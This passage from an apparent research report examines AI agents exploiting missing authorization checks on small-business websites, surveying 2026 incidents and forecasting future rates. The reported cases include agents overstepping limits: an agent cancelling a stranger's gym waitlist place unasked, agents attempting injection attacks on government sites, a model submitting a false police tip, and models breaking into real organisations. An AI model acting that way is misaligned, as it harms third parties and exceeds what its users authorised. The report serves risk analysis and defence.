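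These differences suggest that agents would misbehave less on real sites than in the tests. A missing ownership check could have the opposite effect, because the server doesn't refuse the request. The agents in Jha and colleagues' permission and request-limit tests, like those in *Permission Denied*, at least received a message that something was off limits, and a more cautious agent could have stopped there. An agent that cancels Tom's salon appointment receives the same confirmation as it would for Priya's own, so it has to recognise for itself that the booking belongs to somebody else.

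After discovering that some of its models had reached real organisations during hacking exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including security tests, other evaluations and training runs. The search looked first for signs of internet access, and a model then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate for cases like the salon's, because the search looked for a different kind of failure and drew on tests and training instead of customers' errands.

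An experiment closer to the salon's case would give agents plain requests from customers and a normal booking page whose server doesn't check who owns a booking. Some runs would have suitable alternatives and others none, and the agent could ask the customer a question. The researchers would also run the same requests against a server with the check in place, to see how often agents try to change other people's bookings whether or not the attempt works. They would need hundreds of runs for each model, because behavior that occurs in one run in 200 would usually not appear in ten runs, yet could still matter to a vendor that handles thousands of bookings a day.

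## Reported cases of agents exploiting flaws during ordinary tasks

The published real-world case closest to the salon example is the Australian gym booking that Lu and Bengio describe and Aikido imitated on its mock site. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, first reported the case in August 2026. Over the next two months, researchers and model developers disclosed other cases in which agents attacked or misused real websites during routine work, often while looking up public statistics.

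### The gym waitlist

Andrew, as the ABC called him, works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. He was using OpenClaw, the agent system in Aikido's test, with one of Anthropic's Claude models. He found booking his gym classes a chore, so he asked the agent to do it. The agent soon reported that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. The fullest retelling is The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

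Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that the server did not check authorization when someone cancelled another customer's reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it replied that it couldn't. The server did check authorization for making reservations and joining waitlists, so the agent could not put the other person back. That person would have to rejoin at the end of the queue. If those checks had also been missing, the agent could have repaired the damage by exploiting a second flaw.

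The cancellation moved Andrew up one place. Removing any of the three people ahead of him would have had the same effect, but the person in first place presumably had the best chance of getting into the class, and so the most to lose.

Andrew then asked the agent to report the flaw to the company that makes the booking software, and he approved the email it drafted. The company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond to the ABC. According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have contacted the person who lost the place.

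### Where the accounts differ

The most important disagreement is over when the agent cancelled the stranger's place. The Next Web, citing the ABC, says this happened before Andrew asked about the waitlist. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* both say it happened after. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes the ABC passage, in which Andrew asks his question and the agent "came back" to tell him what it had done while testing its capabilities. The passage shows that Andrew found out after he asked, but not whether the agent cancelled the place before or after his question.

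Smaller details are also inconsistent. A reader of Schneier's blog noticed that the ABC's article describes the agent booking "months" ahead in one place and "several weeks" ahead in another. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which Aikido later tested. But Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, told Information Age that the exact model wasn't specified. He added that the latest models from leading developers usually reject this kind of behaviour, so it would help to know which one Andrew was using.

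Some readers doubt that it happened at all. In the most upvoted comment in a Reddit discussion, a user pointed out that Andrew sells AI products and might gain from a story about how capable they are. The ABC published some of the messages, but these are the agent's own account, and the software company would not discuss the matter. But Andrew stayed anonymous, which makes publicity a less likely motive. Aikido's agent also did much the same thing later on a mock site, though this shows only that such a thing can happen. The story is probably true in outline.

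### Did the agent overstep or obey?

Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, called the case a "textbook alignment failure" in Information Age. Andrew had asked for a booking, and the agent found a flaw, exploited it and then removed another customer. Security researcher Florian Roth disagreed, according to The Next Web. He argued that Andrew had explicitly asked to move to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do so, which would mean the agent served its user too faithfully.

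Roth's argument depends on the disputed order of events. If the agent had already cancelled the stranger's place, Andrew's question can't have caused it. If the question came first, Andrew bears some responsibility, because he wanted to get ahead of three people who had joined the queue before him. But he asked whether it was possible, and "no" would have been an acceptable answer. As soon as he learned of the change, he told the agent to reverse it, which suggests that he had not wanted anyone removed.

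Lawrence Bonk of Engadget wrote that AI companies routinely advertise agents by showing them make bookings, and that customers can hardly be expected to tell an agent not to hack anything when they ask it to book a gym class. TechRadar's Graham Barlow now adds a line to every request telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Such an instruction would probably have helped Andrew, but few customers will think to add one before something goes wrong.

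The early bookings are easier to classify. In every version of the story, the agent got around the gym's date limit without Andrew asking it to, so the bookings were incidental exploitation however one interprets his question about the waitlist. They also did less obvious harm, although members who kept to the limit may have found popular classes fuller by the time they could book.

### Attacks during statistics lookups

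Agents run by OpenAI behaved similarly on a larger scale, although they were in training or evaluation rather than working for a customer. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the public records of a service that opens web addresses on request and checks the pages for security threats. Agents had been using the service to fetch pages they could not reach directly. The researchers, from the AI research organisation Transluce and several other institutions, found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

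In three episodes, the agents tried to exploit security flaws in websites after failing to get data from them by normal means. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. They made only a few attempts, and none seems to have worked, but the public records are incomplete and Cable and colleagues could not rule out successes elsewhere.

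A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported failed attempts on two more sites. This time the evidence came partly from a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including an attempt to exploit an injection flaw. They seem to have been trying to answer a question from a public test of web research, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of the 899 requests contained attacks, and the agents were apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

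The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is stronger for some sites than for others. Cable and colleagues tie the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, because the targets, methods and timing match. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai". The researchers do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

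### The Australian government's disclosure

On 23 September, the day Transluce published its first findings, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. The agent had reached public and non-public health data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) identifies the site as a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reports that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. Agents also breached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

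OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August, while reviewing training and evaluation records after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It notified Medicare on 10 September. Albanese complained that the warning came almost three months late and that OpenAI had only emailed a generic government inbox. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had waited because it wanted to give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and now gives agents stored copies of web pages instead.

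OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. By then the company had notified a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). At the same hearing, Anthropic said a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

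OpenAI decided that the incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, unlike those at the other agencies, did not meet its threshold for disclosure, because what the agents did "seemed consistent with public access". Transluce's finding that agents tried to exploit flaws there doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the attempts apparently failed and the agents may have obtained only public data. But a developer that reports only successful break-ins will leave out attempts that could have succeeded on a less secure site.

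Investigators at the security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining the public evidence. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found that agents had reached staging environments, which are versions of a site that its owner uses for testing. They also found that some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, so they could not rule out access to sensitive data, and the full extent of the access may never be known.

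OpenAI's agents were not doing these routine tasks for an ordinary customer. Developers typically reward a model during training for completing its task, so these agents may have been under more pressure to find an answer than Priya's agent would be to book a haircut. They also worked in large numbers. The cases are therefore better evidence that a routine research question can lead to an attack than of how often a customer's agent would attempt one.

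### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of milder behaviour by Claude models. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in one of their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

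The cases involving the server flaw and the paywalled data are closest to incidental exploitation. The paywall case could easily happen to a small business. If a customer's agent gets past the payment check on a property database or a set of training videos, the firm selling access loses a sale and may have no reason to suspect it.

The best-documented case involved no security flaw. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip from an imaginary witness who recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data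 and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026) and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anderson's Associated Press report, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), mentions another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

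An authorization check would not have prevented the false tip, because the police wanted anyone to be able to use the form. A salon has the same problem with its enquiry form or booking page. An agent that fills these in with invented details can waste the staff's time even if the software is secure.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

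### Break-ins during hacking exercises

Claude models have compromised organisations during hacking tests, but those cases belong in a separate category because evaluators had told the models to attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and they attacked real organisations.

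These break-ins are relevant here mainly because they were simple. The models exploited weak passwords and parts of a server that required no login, and Anthropic says the models did not find or use any complex vulnerability. In the most serious case, models in four runs of the same exercise attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. They obtained passwords and other credentials, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

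In another exercise, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application through an injection flaw and a page that exposed credentials. The model needed only one way in and had no reason to test the other targets thoroughly, so this single break-in doesn't measure how many of them were insecure.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic missed a fourth break-in, from January, in its first search and found it only in August. In its September follow-up, Anthropic revised its view that these had been mainly operational failures. It now thinks that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack. The October cases show that models sometimes exploit flaws without being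 told to attack, but they don't refute Anthropic's view, since it regards them as much less severe.

### The cases compared

| Case | Task | Weakness | Harm | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym waitlist | Book classes | Missing ownership check on cancellations | A customer lost first place in the queue | The user, apparently the same evening |
| US Department of Education | Look up school statistics | None found; the attempt failed | More than 200,000 requests, but no impact that the department observed | Transluce, which told the department after 100 days |
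| Medicare portal | Apparently health research | Inadequate protection of a non-public site | Access to non-public data, but not to medical records | OpenAI, after about two months |
| Philadelphia police | Invent and perform tasks on web pages | None needed | A false tip, which nobody investigated | Anthropic, after 72 days |
| Three organisations in hacking tests | Break into a fictional company | Weak passwords, missing logins and similar mistakes | Stolen credentials and access to live data | Anthropic, after up to about three months |

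None of the affected organisations raised the alarm. The gym case came to light quickly because the agent told its user what it had done and he objected. The other cases took months to come to light, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had records of their agents' actions and security staff who could search those records.

Known harm from the ordinary tasks was small, apart from access to non-public Medicare data. The gym case is the only one in the table that clearly involves BOLA, and the only one in which the agent was working for a customer. A single case is weak evidence about small businesses in general, although the tests by Aikido and by Jha and colleagues make it less likely that this one was an anomaly.

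### Why the cases give no rate

Estimating how often agents exploit flaws they encounter would require knowing how many tasks led an agent to an exploitable flaw and in how many of those the agent used it. Nobody publishes either number for tasks agents do for customers. Anthropic found its first three incidents among 141,006 test runs, but this doesn't give a rate for ordinary tasks, because the models were supposed to be hacking something and most of the runs presumably never reached the open internet.

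The number of public reports is a poor guide to the number of incidents, because several things have to happen before an incident becomes public. Suppose that agents tell their users about half the flaws they exploit, one informed user in 20 contacts the vendor or a journalist, and one in ten of those contacts leads to a published story. There would then be one story for every 400 incidents. If half of the informed users made contact and half of those contacts led to a story, there would be one for every eight. All these shares are invented except the agents' disclosure rate, which roughly matches how often the agents in Jha and colleagues' experiments disclosed their misbehaviour.

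Developers could report these cases better because they don't depend on users to complain, but few publish what they know. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says that security incidents or concerns have been published for five of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. The other 25 may have had no incidents, or their developers may not have looked for them or may not have disclosed them. A developer that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results, as Anthropic did, can easily appear to have the worst record.

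The incidents a developer finds also depend on what it searches for. Anthropic found the false police tip 19 days after publishing the results of its search through 481 million transcripts. It had searched for break-ins of similar or greater severity, so an invented witness statement would not have counted.

Public incident databases reflect journalists' choices about what to cover. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor that draws on news articles. It places the gym in Melbourne, while the other accounts give the location only as Australia. The case attracted dozens of articles largely because it may have been the first of its kind in the country. Later cases like it might attract none, so reports could become rarer even as incidents became more common.

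Publicity can also exaggerate the problem. Companies that sell AI or security products may benefit from stories about powerful agents. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the developers' summer disclosures were necessary but had also worked as "highly effective hype marketing". A false or embellished story could therefore enter the record, and a single incident could look like several if many outlets repeated it.

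### Why small victims are probably undercounted

Most of the identified victims are government bodies, partly because of where researchers looked and which victims could draw public attention. A prime minister can hold a press conference when a developer sends a late warning to the wrong inbox, but a salon owner might well mistake such an email for phishing, the kind of attack small firms know best.

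Transluce's method would also miss most errands at small firms, because it relies on public services that agents used to fetch pages they could not otherwise reach. Priya's agent would log in to the salon's site with her account, and its request to cancel Tom's appointment would appear only in the booking vendor's records.

Small firms may already be among the organisations that Anthropic has declined to name. Haiku 4.5 was visiting randomly selected pages, many of which could have belonged to small firms, and government agencies ran only some of the sites in the October report. Withholding names protects organisations that haven't fixed their flaws, but it also prevents anyone outside Anthropic from counting how many of the unnamed organisations are small businesses.

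The victim of an incident may not learn what happened, even after it becomes public. In the gym case, the software company received an email about the flaw, and journalists wrote about the agent, its user and its developer, but the person who had been first in the queue may still think that the gym made a mistake.

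## How wider agent use may change the number of incidents

If customers' agents sometimes use flaws unasked, more agents should mean more incidents. Nobody publishes how often this happens, but a rough forecast can multiply estimates for each step that leads to an incident:

incidents per year = agent tasks at small firms' services × share reaching a flawed service × chance the task meets an obstacle × chance the agent oversteps × chance it succeeds

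Priya's agent meets an obstacle when it finds the diary full. It oversteps if it tries to cancel Tom's appointment, and the attempt succeeds if the server cancels the appointment. The probability of each step is calculated only from tasks in which the earlier steps happened.

### How many people use agents

Chatbots are already common in the United States. Ipsos (2026) found that half of Americans had used an AI service in the past week, and a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily and 51% never used them. Agents have far fewer users. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults in which 8% used agents and 40% would hand over at least one everyday task, most often booking a restaurant (12%). The publisher, Channel V Media, sells services that help companies appear in AI answers,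 and one of its documents put current use at 7%.

Many people are reluctant to let an agent spend their money. According to YouGov, 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and 24% would insist on approving every transaction. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of respondents did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping. A haircut puts less money at risk than a television, so people may let agents make bookings before they let them shop.

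Website traffic also suggests that use is low. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, analysed 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to sites using Packer's detection service. Agents acting for a person made up 0.2% of visitors, or about 0.35% after excluding other bots, which were 44% of visitors. The low figure is more credible because a company that sells agent detection would gain more from a high one.

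Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) gives an even lower share. Clarity, a free service that records how visitors use websites, studied 979 shopping sites with heavy agent traffic. On the busiest day, 28 November, these sites had 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human sessions, so agents accounted for roughly 0.09% of the total. Clarity appears to have picked sites by their number of agent sessions, which favours large shops, so the share could be higher on smaller sites.

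Headlines such as Wheatley's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) rely on counts that include automated programs of every kind. Packer explains that the internet company Cloudflare's often-quoted figure of over 60% covers all fetches of web pages, including those by simple programs that never run a page's code. Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) reports that visits from AI harvesting bots, which collect content and have no reason to book appointments, rose by more than 60% in a year.

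Packer's 0.2% could still leave out the most relevant visits, because the service detects only agents that use a real browser. It would not count an agent that sends commands straight to the salon's API, the kind most likely to go beyond what the page allows.

Agent traffic is growing, but nobody has measured it for long. *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026) describes an earlier Clarity study of 5.2 million agent sessions on 230,511 sites between 13 August and 9 September. Clarity reported growth of 88% in three weeks but didn't give the starting volume. Packer calculates that the average site in the study had less than one agent session a day. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites the security company DataDome for a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter. Over Thanksgiving week, agent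 sessions on Clarity's shopping sites rose 23% from the days before, and human sessions rose 16%. Meta was paying users of its Muse agent $25 after their first $100 purchase that weekend, so some of the growth may not last.

Most of these visits are probably browsing. Clarity detected a purchase in only 0.2% of the 5.1 million agent sessions between 18 and 30 November, although about half included some action, such as adding an item to a cart. Clarity's data don't distinguish the agent's actions from its user's. Outside shopping, most agent activity is still software engineering, according to Anthropic data cited in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Agents writing code seldom use small-business software such as a salon's booking system.

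### A chain of estimates

A middle estimate for 2028 is 200 million agent tasks worldwide involving small firms' services, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of five. It allows for some growth and draws on two rough calculations. In the first, 8% of the United States' roughly 270 million adults, or nearly 22 million people, each send an agent to a small firm's service once a month, which makes about 260 million tasks a year. The second uses data from the earlier Clarity study. *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse* (Naghdy, 2026) puts agent sessions in that study at almost 2 million a week, or about 100 million a year. Only some of those sessions involved a small firm and an action, but the study also covered only part of the web and three companies' agents.

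| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks at small firms' services in 2028 | 50 million | 200 million | 1 billion | Some evidence, from surveys and traffic |
| Share reaching a service with a usable flaw | 2% | 5% | 15% | Some evidence, from audits |
| Chance the task meets an obstacle | 5% | 10% | 20% | Guess |
| Chance the agent oversteps | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | Mostly a guess, informed by experiments |
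| Chance it succeeds | 20% | 40% | 60% | Guess |
| **Incidents in 2028** | **10** | **2,000** | **360,000** | |

The flaw estimates are well below the 10% to 65% of applications that may have some access control flaw, because many of those flaws would not help a customer get an appointment. The estimates for overstepping are far below the rates in the experiments, because those tests left agents few alternatives or pointed them at the API. An agent may fail even on a flawed server, because it has to work out which command to send.

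In the middle case, one task in 100,000 ends in an incident. The low and high cases are extreme because each requires all five estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If each estimate has an 80% chance of falling between its low and high values, and the five errors are independent, adding the squared errors on a logarithmic scale gives an 80% range of about 150 to 23,000 total incidents. The estimates for volume and overstepping account for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. Model developers have data on both, so they could narrow the forecast more than anyone else.

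The gym waitlist, the one known customer case, offers a weak check. If volume in 2026 is a tenth of the middle estimate and the other middle estimates are unchanged, there would be about 200 incidents this year. Those would probably lead to one published story or none if one incident in 400 were published, and about 25 if one in eight were. The single known case fits the lower share better, but both shares are invented and one case can't confirm them.

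The chain also leaves out agents that use a flaw without first meeting an obstacle. An agent that calls the API because doing so is faster might book beyond a date limit without being refused, as Andrew's agent may have done. Including such cases would raise the count, though most would do less harm than a cancelled appointment.

### Many visits to the same flaw

A risk that is negligible for one salon can be close to a certainty for its software vendor. Suppose each agent visit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a flaw, meaning that the agent finds a missing check and uses it. If p is the chance per visit and the visits are independent, the probability of at least one incident in n visits is:

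1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.2% of visits come from agents, which is Packer's figure, a salon whose booking page gets 25,000 visits a year would have 50 agent visits and a 0.5% chance of an incident that year, or an average of one every 200 years. A vendor serving 400 such salons would have 20,000 agent visits a year, with an average of about two incidents and about an 86% chance of at least one.

If agent use grew tenfold, the salon's chance of an incident would rise to about 4.9%. The vendor's chance could hardly rise further, but the vendor would expect 20 incidents a year. An owner who judged the risk from her own salon would still rarely see an incident.

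Real visits are not independent, because every salon on a vendor's system shares the same code. Suppose one vendor in ten has the flaw, and each visit to that vendor's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. Averaged over all vendors, the chance per visit is still 1 in 10,000. But a vendor with 20,000 visits now has only about a 10% chance of any incident, because only one vendor in ten has the flaw. A vendor that has it should expect about 20 incidents. The average is still two incidents per vendor, but they all occur at the vendors with the flaw.

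Before the first report, a vendor's best estimate of the risk per visit is 1 in 10,000. After it, the vendor knows its software has the flaw, and the estimate rises to 1 in 1,000. A vendor that treats an odd cancellation as a one-off could therefore underestimate the risk tenfold.

Copies of the same model also tend to behave alike. Meta's and OpenAI's agents accounted for about 97% of agent sessions in Clarity's November data, and almost all 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. If an update raised a widely used model's rate of overstepping from 0.5% to 2%, that model's incidents would quadruple at every salon its users visit, even if the salons changed nothing. An improved model would reduce incidents just as widely. In *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, Zecchini (2026) reports that agents' behaviour changed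 materially between models in less than a year of testing, and warns that a new model may introduce a different failure.

These shared causes make the yearly count hard to predict even if the averages are right. One flaw at a large vendor, combined with one careless model, could produce more incidents in a month than all other services have in a year.

### Agents that look like ordinary customers

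Many of these incidents would leave no evidence that an agent was involved. The AI Agent Index covers 30 agents, and for 21 of them it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is acting. Only seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. The Index describes products as of the end of 2025, and some may have changed since.

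Tom may well blame the salon, and the salon may blame Tom or its receptionist. An owner who suspects an agent would have trouble proving it if the cancellation appears to come from Priya's browser.

Websites have other ways to recognise agents. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which studies AI use by people answering online surveys, tested three browser agents and found that they entered text in distinctive patterns. Claude's agent correctly identified itself 33 times, named ChatGPT once and denied using a language model once. *FP-Agent* (2026) develops a method for fingerprinting seven browsing agents. A software vendor may be able to use such methods even if a salon can't.

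If vendors could recognise agents, they could count how often agents act on other people's records and use those counts in place of some of the guesses in the chain.

### What could lower the count

If agent tasks grow tenfold, the product of the other four terms must fall by 90% to keep the number of incidents steady. Halving three of them would cut the product by only 87.5%. No single precaution is likely to offset that much growth, but several together could.

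Developers can train models to leave other people's records alone. This is probably the fastest remedy, because one update can reach millions of users without any action by small businesses or their software vendors. But as models become more capable, they also get better at finding workarounds. If a new model tries to get at those records half as often but succeeds twice as often when it tries, the number of incidents stays the same.

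Agents can also ask before they act. The browser agents in the Index that seek approval do so only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying, and cancelling a haircut is neither. Even if Priya's agent did ask, it would have to make clear that the appointment was Tom's, because most people would approve a request to "update the booking". Frequent questions also lead users to agree without reading and remove much of the reason for using an agent.

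*Building Browser Agents* (2025), drawing on experience of running a commercial browser agent, argues that security must rely on limits written into the program rather than on a model's judgement. For example, the agent's software could refuse to change any booking that does not appear on the user's own bookings page. That would protect Tom whatever the model proposed. However, someone would have to adapt the rule to each booking system, and it would be hard to enforce on an agent that writes and runs its own code.

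An official interface for agents could remove some of the obstacles they meet and some of the opportunities for incidents. If it showed the salon's free hours and offered a proper waitlist, Priya's agent would have less reason to look for another route. Naghdy describes a Microsoft assistant that small firms can add to their sites and connect to booking tools such as Square, Jobber and Calendly. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so a vendor would not need a separate interface for each of them. But the vendor's server must still check who owns each record, and the old API usually stays open because the website needs it.

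Blocking agents altogether is cheaper, and most firms would lose very few customers by doing it now. It works best against agents that identify themselves, which may be the more careful ones. According to the Index, the agent Browser Use is advertised as able to get past anti-bot systems, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* also found that some agents could avoid restrictions. A block could also prompt the kind of workaround that Jha and colleagues saw when sites refused their agents. Firms should probably fix the server first and use blocking as a supplement.

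AI-assisted repair can reduce the share of services with a flaw. Language models can now read a whole program and test whether one customer can reach another's records, which used to require an expensive specialist. Someone still has to check the repairs, because Deng and colleagues found that some AI repairs were faulty. Where each firm runs its own copy of the software, the repair must also be installed on every copy.

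### Why repairs arrive late

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, showed this in October 2026. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes both flaws as critical and reports that they set off mass patching worldwide. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a server, which is far more serious than a missing check on appointments.

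PHP's maintainers released the patches on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. Attackers therefore had four days when no website could install an official patch, then a longer period when many had not installed one. Within a week, researchers had revealed another major bug that was not getting an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*).

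Some websites could not install the official fixes. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists none for PHP 8.1 and older versions, and Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions. The owners of these sites would first have to move to a newer version, which can break old code. A salon that had a freelancer build its site years ago might have to pay for a partial rewrite. Some hosting companies and other suppliers may provide unofficial fixes, but owners have to know that they need one.

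The harm seems to have been smaller than many people feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed exploitation but no wave of successful attacks by late October. Slow patching does not always lead to disaster, and publicity probably prompted many owners and hosting companies to act quickly.

An ownership flaw in a small booking plugin would get no such publicity. Suppose AI tools let its maintainers repair the flaw in a day, half of the salons using it install updates automatically, and a fifth never update. The salons with automatic updates would be safe within days, but those that never update would keep the flaw until they replaced the plugin. Finding the flaw sooner would not help them, and it might make matters worse, because a published repair shows attackers where to look.

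AI-assisted repair should reduce incidents first in vendor-hosted software, where the vendor installs fixes for its customers. A growing share of the remaining incidents would then occur on sites that nobody maintains. New AI-built applications could add to these incidents if their owners never ask for an audit.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

Published forecasts about agents mostly concern adoption and money, and the three discussed here do not predict how often agents will misuse small firms' software. The AI Agent Index cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by 2030, but cautions that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Packer writes that nobody knows whether agents might reach 5% of web traffic within a few months. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of OpenAI's own staff, who use agents heavily,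 to show what adoption might look like with few obstacles, but stresses that OpenAI is not a typical organisation.

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates.

| Forecast | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In the last quarter of 2028, agents acting for people make up at least 2% of non-bot website visitors | 65% | Broad traffic measurements by Packer, Microsoft Clarity or a comparable source put the share below 2% |
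| By 31 December 2028, at least five more published cases describe a customer's agent changing a stranger's record, unasked, during an ordinary task | 75% | Press reports, incident databases and developers' disclosures contain fewer than five |
| By 31 December 2028, a vendor or model developer confirms that agents on ordinary tasks used one flaw to change at least 100 customers' records | 15% | No vendor or developer confirms such a case |
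| In the UK breaches survey published in 2028, no more than 2% of businesses report unauthorised access by outsiders | 80% | The survey asks a comparable question and the figure is above 2% |

Agents' share of non-bot visitors would have to double about every ten months to rise from Packer's 0.35% to 2%. That is much slower than the growth Clarity reported in the summer, but early growth often slows, and most Americans still say they don't want an AI to shop for them. A share above 5% would suggest that the middle estimate of 200 million tasks is too low.

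At the middle estimate of 2,000 incidents, 2028 alone would bring five more published cases, even under the most pessimistic assumption about publicity (one story per 400 incidents). The main reasons to doubt this are that journalists may lose interest and that customers who benefit when an agent oversteps have little reason to report it. If fewer than five cases are published even after agent use has grown several times over, the estimate of how often agents overstep is probably too high, unless vendors' logs show otherwise.

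A confirmed cluster of 100 incidents at one vendor is much less likely. In the middle case, each agent task at a flawed service has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an incident, so 100 incidents would take about 500,000 tasks. A large booking company could have that many by 2028, but the cluster would be confirmed only if the company missed the flaw for months, then searched its logs and admitted what it found.

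The UK figure is now 1%, and it could stay there even if the high case is right, because a salon would see what looks like an ordinary cancellation and not report it. A rise above 2% would more likely come from criminals using AI, or from firms getting better at detecting intrusions, than from customers' agents taking other customers' appointments.

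## Who bears the cost under present law

When a customer's agent cancels a stranger's appointment, present law mostly leaves each loss with whoever first suffers it. Hacking laws punish people who meant to break in, negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses, and standard contracts cap what a software vendor owes. No court appears to have decided a case in which an agent misused an authorization flaw without being asked to, so lawyers have to reason from rules made for other situations.

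### One cancelled appointment

Suppose Priya's agent cancels Tom's appointment to get her the hour she wanted. Tom loses half a day and the £15 he spent on fares. The salon gives him a free haircut worth £40 as an apology. The booking vendor later spends £2,000 investigating the cancellation and adding the missing authorization check. The amounts are invented, but losses of this size largely explain who bears the cost, because hardly anyone goes to court over £40.

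| Party | Loss | Where it probably stays |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, the displaced customer | £15 and half a day | Mostly with Tom, who may get any deposit back from the salon |
| The salon | £40 | With the salon, because of the vendor's contract terms |
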